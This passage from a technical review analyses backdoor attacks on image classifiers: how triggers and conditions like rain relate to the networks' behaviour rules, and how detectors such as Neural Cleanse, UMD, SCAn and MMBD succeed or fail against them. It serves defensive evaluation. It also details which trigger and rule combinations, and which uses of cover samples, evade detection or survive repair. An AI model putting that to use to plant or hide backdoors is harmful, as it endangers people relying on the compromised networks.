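The lowest rate in the main experiments was 63.4%, for an input-aware backdoor on Tiny ImageNet. Abad and colleagues applied two repair methods to the CIFAR-10 networks. After the repairs, the original triggers succeeded on only 8% to 21% of pictures, but a new search still found patterns that succeeded on 63% to 87%. They conclude that removing a trigger can leave the backdoor in place.

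Alternative triggers must exist in a weak sense. If a network still gives the attacker's output after a slight change to one irrelevant pixel of T(x), the attacker's patch plus that change is a different trigger function with the same effect. The scattered points in the warping networks are a more interesting example, because they look nothing like a warp.

Abad and colleagues make the stronger claim that their patterns use the same backdoor as the original trigger, but the evidence for this is weak. Small calculated changes can also mislead networks that have no backdoor, as Huang and colleagues' positive triggers did. Abad and colleagues acknowledge that reaching the target class doesn't prove that a pattern used the backdoor, and they rely on the backdoor direction to rule out other explanations.

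But that direction mostly points towards the target class. When they moved the internal values of 100 clean pictures along it, the average probability of the target class rose from about 7% to nearly 100%. Any change that makes the network more likely to classify a picture as an airplane might move the values in a similar direction. Their formal definition of the "backdoor region" doesn't help either, since it includes every internal state that the network classifies as the target, even those of real airplanes. A search that ignored the direction also worked on 93.6% to 100% of the CIFAR-10 pictures.

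The paper does not report running the same search on networks without a backdoor, which would show how much the backdoor contributes. A retraining experiment leaves the same doubt. When Abad and colleagues retrained networks on pictures with the original trigger and correct labels, that trigger's success rate usually fell to near chance. When they retrained the CIFAR-10 patch network on correctly labelled pictures with the alternative patterns, those patterns still succeeded 97.7% of the time. They take this as a sign that the backdoor region is broad, but a general weakness to small calculated changes would produce the same result.

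These patterns are also specified differently from a patch or a warp. Abad and colleagues calculate a separate pattern for each picture, using the network and the target class. The resulting function T′ so has no description independent of the behaviour, unlike the patch that originally planted the backdoor. The weakest reading of the separation claim requires such a description.

The intended trigger T describes what the attacker did, but other changes to the input can produce the same output, so someone who has only the network can't work backwards to a single trigger. In the extreme case, even a digit classifier with no backdoor will always output 0 if the "trigger" replaces every picture with a photograph of a 0. Abad and colleagues exclude such cases by requiring the triggered input T(x) to be close to the original input x, but this requirement is hard to apply to triggers that warp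 the image.

### Rain as a condition or as part of the trigger

A composite backdoor responds when objects from two classes, such as a car and a plane, appear together. Ma and colleagues classify this as a trigger design, but they classify a white square that works only in rain as a new backdoor type. Both models respond only when two features occur together, so one could equally count rain as half of the trigger. Ma and colleagues come close to saying this when they explain why a repair method failed against their attack. They write that for pictures that have the attribute, such as rain, it can be considered "a partial component of the trigger".

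The objection can be made exact. Let P be the function that adds the square and R a function that adds rain. The same network then fits two descriptions:

- the trigger is P(x), and only rainy pictures respond;
- the trigger is P(R(x)), and all pictures respond.

The first is an attribute-conditioned rule and the second is all-to-one. R is a real case, because Ma and colleagues used image-editing software to add the rain to their traffic-sign pictures. They also mention that an attacker could create other attributes digitally.

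This redescription needs a function that gives any picture the attribute without changing the picture's true class. Ma and colleagues require the attribute to be irrelevant to the main task, which makes such a function possible. A source-specific rule is harder to redescribe. If only marked 7s activate the backdoor, a function could make a marked 3 activate it only by turning the 3 into a 7, which would change its true class.

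The outputs don't settle which feature is the trigger. The table shows how often each feature on its own produced the target label, first when the attacker could only alter training data and then when the attacker controlled the training:

| Attribute | Attribute alone, data only | Square alone, data only | Attribute alone, full control | Square alone, full control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black paper | 0.8% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
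| Rain | 2.5% | 1.1% | 1.3% | 0.6% |
| Smile | 3.9% | 9.6% | 1.8% | 0.4% |
| Open mouth | 4.7% | 8.2% | 2.3% | 2.8% |
| Eyeglasses | 7.5% | 5.6% | 2.7% | 1.2% |

Neither feature has much effect without the other. If we defined the trigger as whichever feature has more effect alone, rain would be the trigger in the traffic sign case. In the smiling face case, the trigger would be the square under one training method and the smile under the other.

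The object detector that overlooks people in a blue T-shirt when it rains is just as symmetrical. It wrongly overlooked people in 5% of pictures with the T-shirt but no rain, and in 4% of pictures with rain but a different T-shirt. The paper swaps its own names for the two kinds of error when it reports these figures.

#### What the attacker applies

One way to separate the trigger from the condition is to define the trigger as what the attacker adds and the condition as what the picture already contains. This matches Ma and colleagues' description of trigger design as something applied to the input. The distinction works well when an attacker pastes a white square onto a photograph taken in the rain, since the square is the trigger and the rain is the condition.

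This distinction works less well for Ma and colleagues' own experiments, in which software added both the square and the rain. Their introductory example, a person who wears sunglasses and smiles, is also difficult because the person controls both features, so the smile would have to count as part of the trigger. With the blue T-shirt, the camera records both the shirt and the weather, and nobody alters the picture. A stranger wearing the same shirt could activate the backdoor by accident.

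A composite backdoor activates on a combination of ordinary features, such as a car and a plane in the same photograph. If a photograph already shows both, the attacker adds nothing, so the backdoor would have an activation condition but no trigger under a definition that requires the attacker to add something. Ma and colleagues classify composites as a trigger design.

More generally, the criterion describes how someone carries out an attack, which can be useful to know, but it doesn't classify the network's behaviour. Under this criterion, an attacker who waits for rain would have an attribute-conditioned backdoor, and one who edits rain into the picture would have an all-to-one backdoor, even if both used the same network.

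#### What varies when T is fixed

Another way to separate trigger from behaviour is to hold the alteration T fixed and see which altered pictures a network responds to. If T adds a white square, some networks respond to it in every picture and others only in pictures with rain. The dependence on rain is then part of the behaviour, because it varies between networks while the alteration stays the same. This criterion doesn't depend on the attacker's circumstances, and it applies in the same way to real and simulated rain.

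The criterion's weakness is that it does not specify which T to fix. If T adds rain, the network responds only to pictures that already have a square, so the square becomes the condition. If T adds both the rain and the square, no condition is left. The criterion also leaves out the mismatched patterns and the other warps because they are not outputs of T. Two networks would therefore count as equivalent even if only one had learned to ignore those patterns and warps.

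#### What ordinary pictures contain

One way to choose T is to look at the clean data. A traffic-sign classifier's ordinary task includes pictures taken in the rain, which it has to classify correctly, but not pictures with a white square in the corner. Rain alone therefore can't be the trigger, because a network that responded to it would misclassify clean pictures. This is probably closest to what Ma and colleagues mean, since they describe their attributes as common, natural features.

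But sunglasses and blue T-shirts are ordinary too, so by this standard the backdoor that needs sunglasses and a smile would have two conditions and no trigger. A car and a plane are also ordinary, and only their combination might be unusual. The criterion works well for artificial marks but poorly for natural triggers, which would matter most when the inputs come from a real camera.

#### How training treats combinations

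The training examples for composite triggers and attribute conditions can have the same structure. In *A4O*, Vu, Tran and colleagues (2025) combine a faint warp, faint noise and a sharpening filter into one trigger. They observe that a network may rely mainly on one component. To prevent this, they also train on pictures with only one component and the correct label. A single component then activates the backdoor only about 20% to 40% of the time, while the full combination works almost every time.

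Ma and colleagues' cover samples, which show the square without the rain, serve the same purpose. The network learns from the same kind of contrast in both attacks, even though nobody would call the sharpening filter a condition, since the attacker always adds it.

Ma and colleagues also compared the two kinds of attack on digits. Their composite backdoor labelled a mixture of a 0 and a 1 as 2. A detector called Beatrix caught the composite backdoor but largely missed the attribute-conditioned one. They say this is because composites still depend on classes. The result shows that the two attacks differ in practice, but it is weak evidence for where to draw the line between trigger and behaviour, because the attacks also differed in other ways. For instance, the composite network's clean accuracy was only 86.1%, compared with 99.1% for the attribute-conditioned network.

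#### What the objection changes

Suppose a square added to an image makes one network assign every traffic sign to the target class, but makes a second network do so only in rain. Given a dry stop sign with the square, the first network outputs the target class and the second outputs "stop". The rain can be described as part of the second network's trigger or as a condition on its behaviour, but under either description the same square has different effects in the two networks.

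The objection does show that not every backdoored network has one correct division into trigger and behaviour. Ma and colleagues' classification depends on taking the square as T, which is reasonable for their experiments because they varied the trigger and kept the rain fixed. Someone studying how networks respond to different kinds of weather could just as reasonably keep the square fixed and vary the rain.

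## What backdoor detectors assume about triggers and behaviours

Someone who downloads a trained network may have a few clean pictures to test it on, but doesn't know the attacker's trigger function T or behaviour rule, so a detector has to rely on a guess about each. If the attacker chooses the trigger and behaviour separately, one guess can be right while the other is wrong, and a detector that easily finds a trigger under one behaviour rule may miss the same trigger under another.

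### Neural Cleanse

Researchers still use Neural Cleanse, a detector from 2019, as a standard comparison. Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, define a backdoor as a hidden pattern that makes a network assign arbitrary inputs to one specific label. Their method treats each label t in turn as the suspected target. Using a set of clean pictures x, it searches for the mask m and pattern p that minimise

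(loss of f(x(1 − m) + pm) for label t) + λ × (sum of the values in m)

This is the patch formula with a mask whose values can be fractions. The first term falls as more pictures receive the label t, and the second falls as the patch shrinks. The method adjusts the weight λ during the search so that more than 99% of the patched pictures receive the label t.

In a digit network without a backdoor, a patch that turns every digit into a 0 has to cover much of the picture. In the always-0 network, the corner pixel is enough, so the mask for 0 should be unusually small. Suppose the search finds a mask of size 15 for the digit 0 and masks of 60, 65, 70, 72, 78, 80, 85, 90 and 95 for the other nine digits. The median size is 75, and the median distance from it is 10. Neural Cleanse computes an "anomaly index" for each mask by dividing its distance from the median by 1.4826 times the median distance.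 If the sizes follow a normal distribution, the index is roughly the number of standard deviations from the median. For the digit 0, it is 60/14.8, or about 4. Wang and colleagues flag a label if its mask is smaller than the median and its index is above 2.

The method was tested on six backdoored networks, each with a single target label. In four of them the trigger was a white square covering about 1% of the image, and the other two had triggers covering 7%. All six had an index above 3, while the matching clean networks stayed below 2. The method was less precise about which labels were infected. In a face-recognition network with 1,283 labels, it flagged the infected label and 23 others.

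The formula contains both guesses. The penalty on m favours a small patch, and using one label t for pictures of every class assumes an all-to-one rule.

### When one assumption fails

The assumption about the trigger can fail even when the trigger is a patch. Wang and colleagues enlarged the white square used as the trigger in a network that classifies German traffic signs, keeping a single target label. Once the square was larger than 14 by 14 pixels, about 19% of the picture, the mask for the target label no longer stood out from the masks for other labels. In the large face network, they could detect patches covering up to 39% of the picture, because getting the network to assign every face to an uninfected label also took a large patch.

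Other trigger families are harder to detect. Zhang and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on single-target CIFAR-10 networks. The index was 7.77 for a patch and 5.67 for a blend, but only 1.56 for an input-aware trigger and 0.81 for a warp, compared with 1.53 for a clean network. *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2022) attributes such failures to the assumption that a trigger is a fixed pattern of pixels, which doesn't fit triggers such as a change of image style.

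The warp result also depends on how the attacker trains the network. When Zhang and colleagues used the same kind of warp without WaNet's noise mode, the index was between 2.35 and 6.08, high enough for detection. These networks had probably learned the pixel-level artefacts that Nguyen and Tran described. So Neural Cleanse can detect a backdoor whose trigger isn't a patch, but only if the network has learned something that a small patch can activate.

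A detector can be wrong about the rule even when the trigger stays the same. Suppose the corner pixel makes the network output the next digit. To test the label 0, Neural Cleanse looks for a patch that turns every digit into 0, but the pixel does this only for 9s. The patch has to change the other digits without the backdoor's help, so it will be large. Restricting the search to 9s would find the pixel, but so would a search for any other label restricted to the preceding digit. All ten masks would then be about equally small, so none would be an outlier.

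Wang and colleagues encountered these two difficulties separately. They planted backdoors for several labels in one traffic-sign network, each with its own trigger. When more than 8 of the 43 labels were infected, the outlier test became unreliable, although the search still recovered the right trigger for each infected label. For source-specific backdoors, they proposed a separate search for every pair of source and target classes. This requires 90 searches instead of 10 for the digit network, and 1,806 instead of 43 for the traffic-sign network. The method worked on a digit network with one infected pair, but they left a detailed evaluation for later.

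### Finding pairs of source and target classes

UMD, which Xiang and colleagues designed to detect X2X attacks, also starts by searching for a trigger for each pair of classes. It doesn't require the number of source classes or their targets in advance. But a small trigger for a single pair isn't good evidence of a backdoor, because some classes are so alike that a small change can turn one into the other even in a clean network, as a few strokes can turn a 3 into an 8.

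UMD therefore checks whether a trigger found for one pair also works for others. It has four steps:

1. For each source class s and target class t, find a small trigger that moves most pictures of s to t.
2. Apply that trigger to pictures from every other source class, and record how often it moves them to each possible target. Xiang and colleagues call this rate transferability.
3. Select a set of pairs whose triggers work well for one another but poorly for pairs outside the set. No source class may appear twice.
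4. Test whether the triggers for the selected pairs are unusually small compared with the rest.

In the next-digit network, the search for a trigger that turns 3s into 4s should find something close to the corner pixel. The same pixel turns 7s into 8s, so transferability from the 3-to-4 pair to the 7-to-8 pair is high. The strokes that turn a 3 into an 8 wouldn't turn a 7 into an 8, so UMD would be unlikely to group those two pairs.

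To choose the set S in step 3, UMD maximises

H(S) = (lowest average transferability between any one pair in S and the others) − (highest average transferability from S to any one pair outside it)

The second term prevents UMD from selecting only the two pairs that transfer best to each other. Step 4 resembles Neural Cleanse's outlier test, but its threshold rises with the number of pairs, since a larger collection will contain more extreme values by chance. At a 5% significance level, the threshold is about 3.2 for the next-digit network, where 80 pairs would lie outside the set, and about 4.0 for a similar attack on 43 classes.

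Using transferability reduced UMD's false alarms. In one test, a version that used only trigger sizes flagged all ten clean CIFAR-10 networks, while the full method flagged one.

Xiang and colleagues compared UMD with five other detectors on 280 backdoored networks. They used two kinds of trigger, a patch and a large X-shaped pattern added to the picture's pixel values. The table shows the share of backdoored CIFAR-10 networks that three of the detectors flagged. K-Arm, an earlier detector that searches for triggers, had the best average of the five compared with UMD.

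| Rule | Neural Cleanse | K-Arm | UMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-to-one | 55% | 100% | 90% |
| Two source classes, two targets | 20% | 90% | 90% |
| Five source classes, five targets | 20% | 70% | 95% |
| Eight source classes, eight targets | 30% | 65% | 85% |
| All-to-all, random targets | 30% | 45% | 95% |
| Average | 31% | 74% | 91% |

UMD's average was higher than K-Arm's by 17 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 4 on German traffic signs and 8 on Imagenette, a collection of larger photographs in ten classes. K-Arm had an advantage in this comparison, because Xiang and colleagues set its threshold using networks they knew to be clean or backdoored, while UMD sets its own. K-Arm did at least as well as UMD on all-to-one attacks in all three collections, so UMD's higher averages come from the other rules.

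UMD still makes assumptions about both the trigger and the rule. It assumes that all the pairs share one trigger, and the search in step 1 has to be set up for a rough form of trigger. Xiang and colleagues ran the method twice, once looking for a patch and once for an added pattern, and flagged a network if either run did. UMD also assumes that the rule depends on the class. Ma and colleagues found that detectors built on class-level statistics did poorly on attribute-conditioned backdoors.

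A one-to-one attack should also be a problem for UMD, since there is no second pair for its trigger to transfer to. Xiang and colleagues report that UMD still detects these attacks, and attribute this to collateral damage, the trigger's unintended effect on other classes. On this explanation, UMD succeeds because the network hasn't learned the attacker's rule exactly.

While preparing the comparison, they found that on Imagenette the patch mostly failed to plant the rules with eight sources or random all-to-all targets, so they left those attacks out. The X-shaped pattern worked with both rules. They altered 200 images per source class for every Imagenette attack, so the amount of altered data can't explain the difference. This bears on the separation claim because it is further evidence that some triggers support a demanding rule better than others when the attacker can only alter training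 data.

### Two groups inside one class

Tang and colleagues' *Demon in the Variant* presents SCAn, a detector that looks for the altered training images instead of reconstructing the trigger. If an attacker has labelled marked 7s as 0, the images labelled 0 include both real zeros and marked 7s. SCAn examines the network's internal values for each class and tests whether they fit two groups much better than one.

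SCAn requires no guess about the trigger's appearance, and a single source class is enough to create a second group. But it works only if the network represents the two groups differently. SCAn also compares each class's score with those of the other classes, so a rule that put a second group in every class could make the comparison less informative.

Zhang and colleagues tested SCAn on 14 attacks on CIFAR-10. It found all the altered images in five attacks and none in the other nine. It missed the blend trigger on CIFAR-10 but found every image altered with it on German traffic signs. It found the input-aware trigger on CIFAR-10 but missed it on the traffic signs. Each comparison used the same trigger family and single-target rule on both datasets, so a label such as "blend, all-to-one" isn't enough to predict whether SCAn will work.

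### Detection without a trigger pattern

Maximum-margin detection, or MMBD, avoids guessing the trigger's form by searching over whole inputs. A classifier gives each class a score before converting the scores into probabilities. For each class t, MMBD looks for any input z, however unlike a real picture, that maximises the margin

g_t(z) − max g_k(z), taken over all classes k other than t

where g_t(z) is the score of class t. The method rests on the idea that networks overfit to backdoor triggers, so the target class can reach an unusually large margin. It needs no clean pictures. However, it still has a guess about the rule built into it, because one class's margin has to stand out from the rest.

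In their 2025 paper on class subspaces, Yang and colleagues point out that a clean class can have a large margin just because it is easy to recognise. Every class gets its score from its ordinary features, but the target class also gets some of its score from the trigger. Yang and colleagues therefore suppress each class's ordinary features during the search.

A small linear example shows why this could help. Suppose a network represents pictures with three numbers. Clean cats vary only in the first number and clean dogs only in the second, while the trigger affects the third. The network scores cats with the weights (10, 0, 0) and dogs with (0, 4, 3), where the 3 comes from a backdoor that targets dogs. Among inputs of length 1, the highest possible score is the length of the weight vector, which is 10 for cats and 5 for dogs, so the clean class looks more suspicious. If the search may use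 only directions perpendicular to a class's own clean pictures, the highest score becomes 0 for cats and 3 for dogs, so the backdoored class looks more suspicious.

Real networks don't separate features so neatly. Yang and colleagues use ten clean pictures per class to estimate which internal features matter to that class, then penalise the detector's search when it produces similar features. They call the method class subspace orthogonalization (CSO) and add it to several existing detectors, including Neural Cleanse and MMBD.

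#### Results by trigger and rule

The CIFAR-10 tests include seven triggers under both an all-to-one and a one-to-one rule. For three of the triggers, Yang and colleagues altered the same share of training images under both rules, so those comparisons are the fairest. The table shows how often each detector flagged a backdoored network and named the right target class:

| Trigger | Rule | Neural Cleanse | MMBD | MMBD with CSO |
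|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | All-to-one | 90% | 82% | 92% |
| Patch | One-to-one | 94% | 66% | 96% |
| Warp | All-to-one | 26% | 90% | 88% |
| Warp | One-to-one | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| Fewer colour levels | All-to-one | 0% | 0% | 36% |
| Fewer colour levels | One-to-one | 0% | 0% | 36% |

Each figure comes from five detection runs on each of ten networks, so one unusual network can change it by up to ten percentage points. Yang and colleagues altered only as many training images as the attacks needed, which makes detection harder than in most earlier papers. MMBD with CSO gave false alarms in 4% of runs on clean CIFAR-10 networks, compared with 14% for MMBD alone.

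The warp results are the clearest evidence that detection can depend on the behaviour. MMBD makes no assumption about the trigger pattern, but it found 90% of the warps when every class responded and none when only one class did.

Yang and colleagues tested ten detectors. All ten did worse on the one-to-one warp than on the all-to-one warp, but six did better on the one-to-one patch than on the all-to-one patch. The patch results therefore don't support their conclusion that one-to-one attacks are consistently harder to detect than all-to-one attacks with similar amounts of altered data.

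The contrast may be due to collateral damage, which was far higher for the patch than for the warp, so the patch networks were closer to all-to-one than the attacker intended. When Yang and colleagues added cover samples to the patch attack, detection fell to 48% for Neural Cleanse, 40% for MMBD and 70% for MMBD with CSO.

### A geometric account of why defences fail

Zhang and colleagues asked in 2024 why every defence they examined failed against at least one attack. They argue that the trigger's appearance doesn't explain it. For example, a pattern of stripes escaped all three of their methods for checking a trained CIFAR-10 network, but all four methods for finding altered training images caught at least 80% of them.

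Zhang and colleagues propose two geometric properties instead. The first is the angle between the gradients for triggered and clean images. If the gradients are nearly perpendicular, a repair method should remove the backdoor without disturbing the ordinary task. To measure the second, which they call linearity, they add random noise to the inputs of the neurons that contribute most to the backdoor and test how well a linear formula predicts the change in those neurons' outputs. A score of 1 is a perfect fit. They expect high linearity to make a trigger easier to reconstruct.

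Linearity matches the Neural Cleanse results on CIFAR-10 well. Of the 13 attacks with a published score, seven scored at least 0.99, and Neural Cleanse detected all of these except the input-aware trigger, which scored 0.99. The other six scored 0.88 or less, and it detected none of them. The pattern was weaker on German traffic signs, where Neural Cleanse detected three of the six attacks with low CIFAR-10 scores. Zhang and colleagues don't give separate linearity scores for the signs, so this is only a rough check.

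The angle is a less reliable guide to whether a repair will work. A composite backdoor had an angle of only 43 degrees and survived most repairs, as expected. But an attack called LIRA, with an angle of 73 degrees and a linearity of 1.00, succeeded on every triggered CIFAR-10 picture after one repair. The warp had a smaller angle, 65 degrees, yet all four repairs reduced its success rate below 2%. A defender can't use either property to choose a repair method in advance, because measuring them requires triggered pictures.

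#### Changing only the responding class

Zhang and colleagues also compared patch, blend and warp triggers under two rules, one where every class responds to the trigger and another where only one class does. The ranges below come from three amounts of altered data for the first rule and three pairs of classes for the second. NAD repairs a network by retraining it to imitate the attention patterns of a clean teacher network.

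| Trigger | Responding classes | Gradient angle | Neural Cleanse index | Attack success after NAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | All | 78–80° | 3.7–5.1 | 0.7–2.5% |
| Patch | One | 47–50° | 2.3–2.8 | 11.5–43.1% |
| Blend | All | 71–74° | 3.2–6.5 | 0.0–2.7% |
| Blend | One | 50–52° | 2.3–2.7 | 5.5–33.4% |
| Warp | All | 60–64° | 2.4–6.1 | 0.9–4.6% |
| Warp | One | 50–53° | 1.9–2.7 | 8.7–13.3% |

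The three triggers had clearly different angles under the first rule, but all the angles were between 47 and 53 degrees under the second, so the number of responding classes mattered more than the trigger. The repairs also worked less well for all three triggers. Zhang and colleagues explain that a network restricted to one class has to use that class's ordinary features as part of the backdoor, so the neurons for the two tasks overlap more.

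Some of the difference may come from the single-class networks' extra training. Neural Cleanse detected eight of the nine single-class networks, but Zhang and colleagues had given it pictures from the right source class, and a real defender wouldn't know which class that was.

These results suggest that neither the trigger nor the rule is enough to predict whether a defence will work. The geometry is a property of the trained network and depends on the trigger, the rule and the training method together.

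### What recent evaluations cover

*Detecting Trojaned DNNs via Spectral Regression Analysis* (Pasini, Kim and Tonella, 2026) presents a detector that checks whether an update has added a backdoor to a previously clean network. For each class, the detector compares the distribution of values in a late layer before and after the update, and it flags the update if the changes are unlike those from clean updates. It classified 95% of networks correctly on average across eight attacks and four image datasets, compared with 64% for Neural Cleanse.

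The eight attacks include patches, blends, warps and image-specific patterns, so the test covers triggers well. But Pasini and colleagues define an attack as giving every triggered input the same target label, and they list no other rule. The method doesn't obviously depend on this, since it measures changes in all classes. It may work just as well on all-to-all backdoors, but the 95% result isn't evidence that it does.

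*Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) uses a far larger set of more than 6,000 backdoored networks. Its detector feeds random numbers directly into a network's final layers and checks whether one class gets an unusually strong response. In the main test, with 4,850 backdoored and 426 clean networks, it detected 99.03% of the backdoored networks and wrongly flagged 2.11% of the clean ones.

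The full study covers 21 attacks with very different triggers, but the detector relies on all of them favouring one target class. Yu and colleagues tested 700 all-to-all networks separately, so the 99.03% doesn't include them. They list all-to-one, all-to-all and clean-label attacks as relationships between source and target, but no source-specific ones.

The main evaluations leave different gaps:

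| Study | Triggers | Rules |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Mostly patches | Mostly all-to-one, with one source-specific test |
| Xiang and colleagues | A patch and an added pattern | All-to-one, all-to-all and three rules in between for each image collection |
| Zhang and colleagues | 14 attacks | A single target, with source-specific tests for three triggers |
| Yang and colleagues | Seven under both rules on CIFAR-10 | All-to-one and one-to-one |
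| Pasini and colleagues | Eight attacks | A single target |
| Yu and colleagues | 21 attacks | Mostly a single target, with separate all-to-all tests |

None of these main evaluations includes untargeted or attribute-conditioned rules.

A detector can have a high average detection rate across many triggers under one rule and still miss most backdoors under another. MMBD detected an average of 78% of backdoors across Yang and colleagues' seven CIFAR-10 triggers under the all-to-one rule, but only 33% under the one-to-one rule, although some of the triggers needed different amounts of altered data under the two rules. Testing more triggers under the all-to-one rule wouldn't have revealed this problem. Reporting only an overall average can also obscure it if few of the tests use another rule. For example, a detector that finds 95% of backdoors for each of 20 triggers under one rule and none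 for a single trigger under another still averages 90% over the 21 tests.

### A fair test grid

A fair evaluation would combine every trigger family with every kind of rule. Five trigger families (patches, blends, warps, input-aware patterns and hidden strings) and five kinds of rule (all-to-one, source-specific, all-to-all, untargeted and attribute-conditioned) give 25 combinations. With 20 networks for each combination on each of four image collections, the test would need 2,000 backdoored networks. That is about a third of the number Yu and colleagues used, so a test of this size is feasible.

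For each combination, the researchers should report how often the network responds to the trigger on the wrong classes, as well as attack success, because a supposedly source-specific network that responds on every class only tests all-to-one detection. If a trigger can't reliably plant a rule, as happened with the patch on Imagenette, they should list that combination in the grid as a failed attack instead of dropping it from the average.

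Using the same amount of altered training data for every attack can leave some attacks much weaker than others, but adjusting the amount until the attacks are equally successful adds another difference between the networks. Reporting results from both approaches would show whether the conclusion depends on this choice.

Researchers should set one detector threshold for the whole grid without using the test networks. They also need clean networks with the same architectures and training methods to measure false alarms. For rules with several targets, a correct answer should identify the pairs of source and target classes, as UMD tries to do, because naming one target would miss most of the backdoor. Researchers should report results separately for each combination of trigger and rule, so that readers can see whether a detector fails on a trigger, on a rule, or only on certain combinations.
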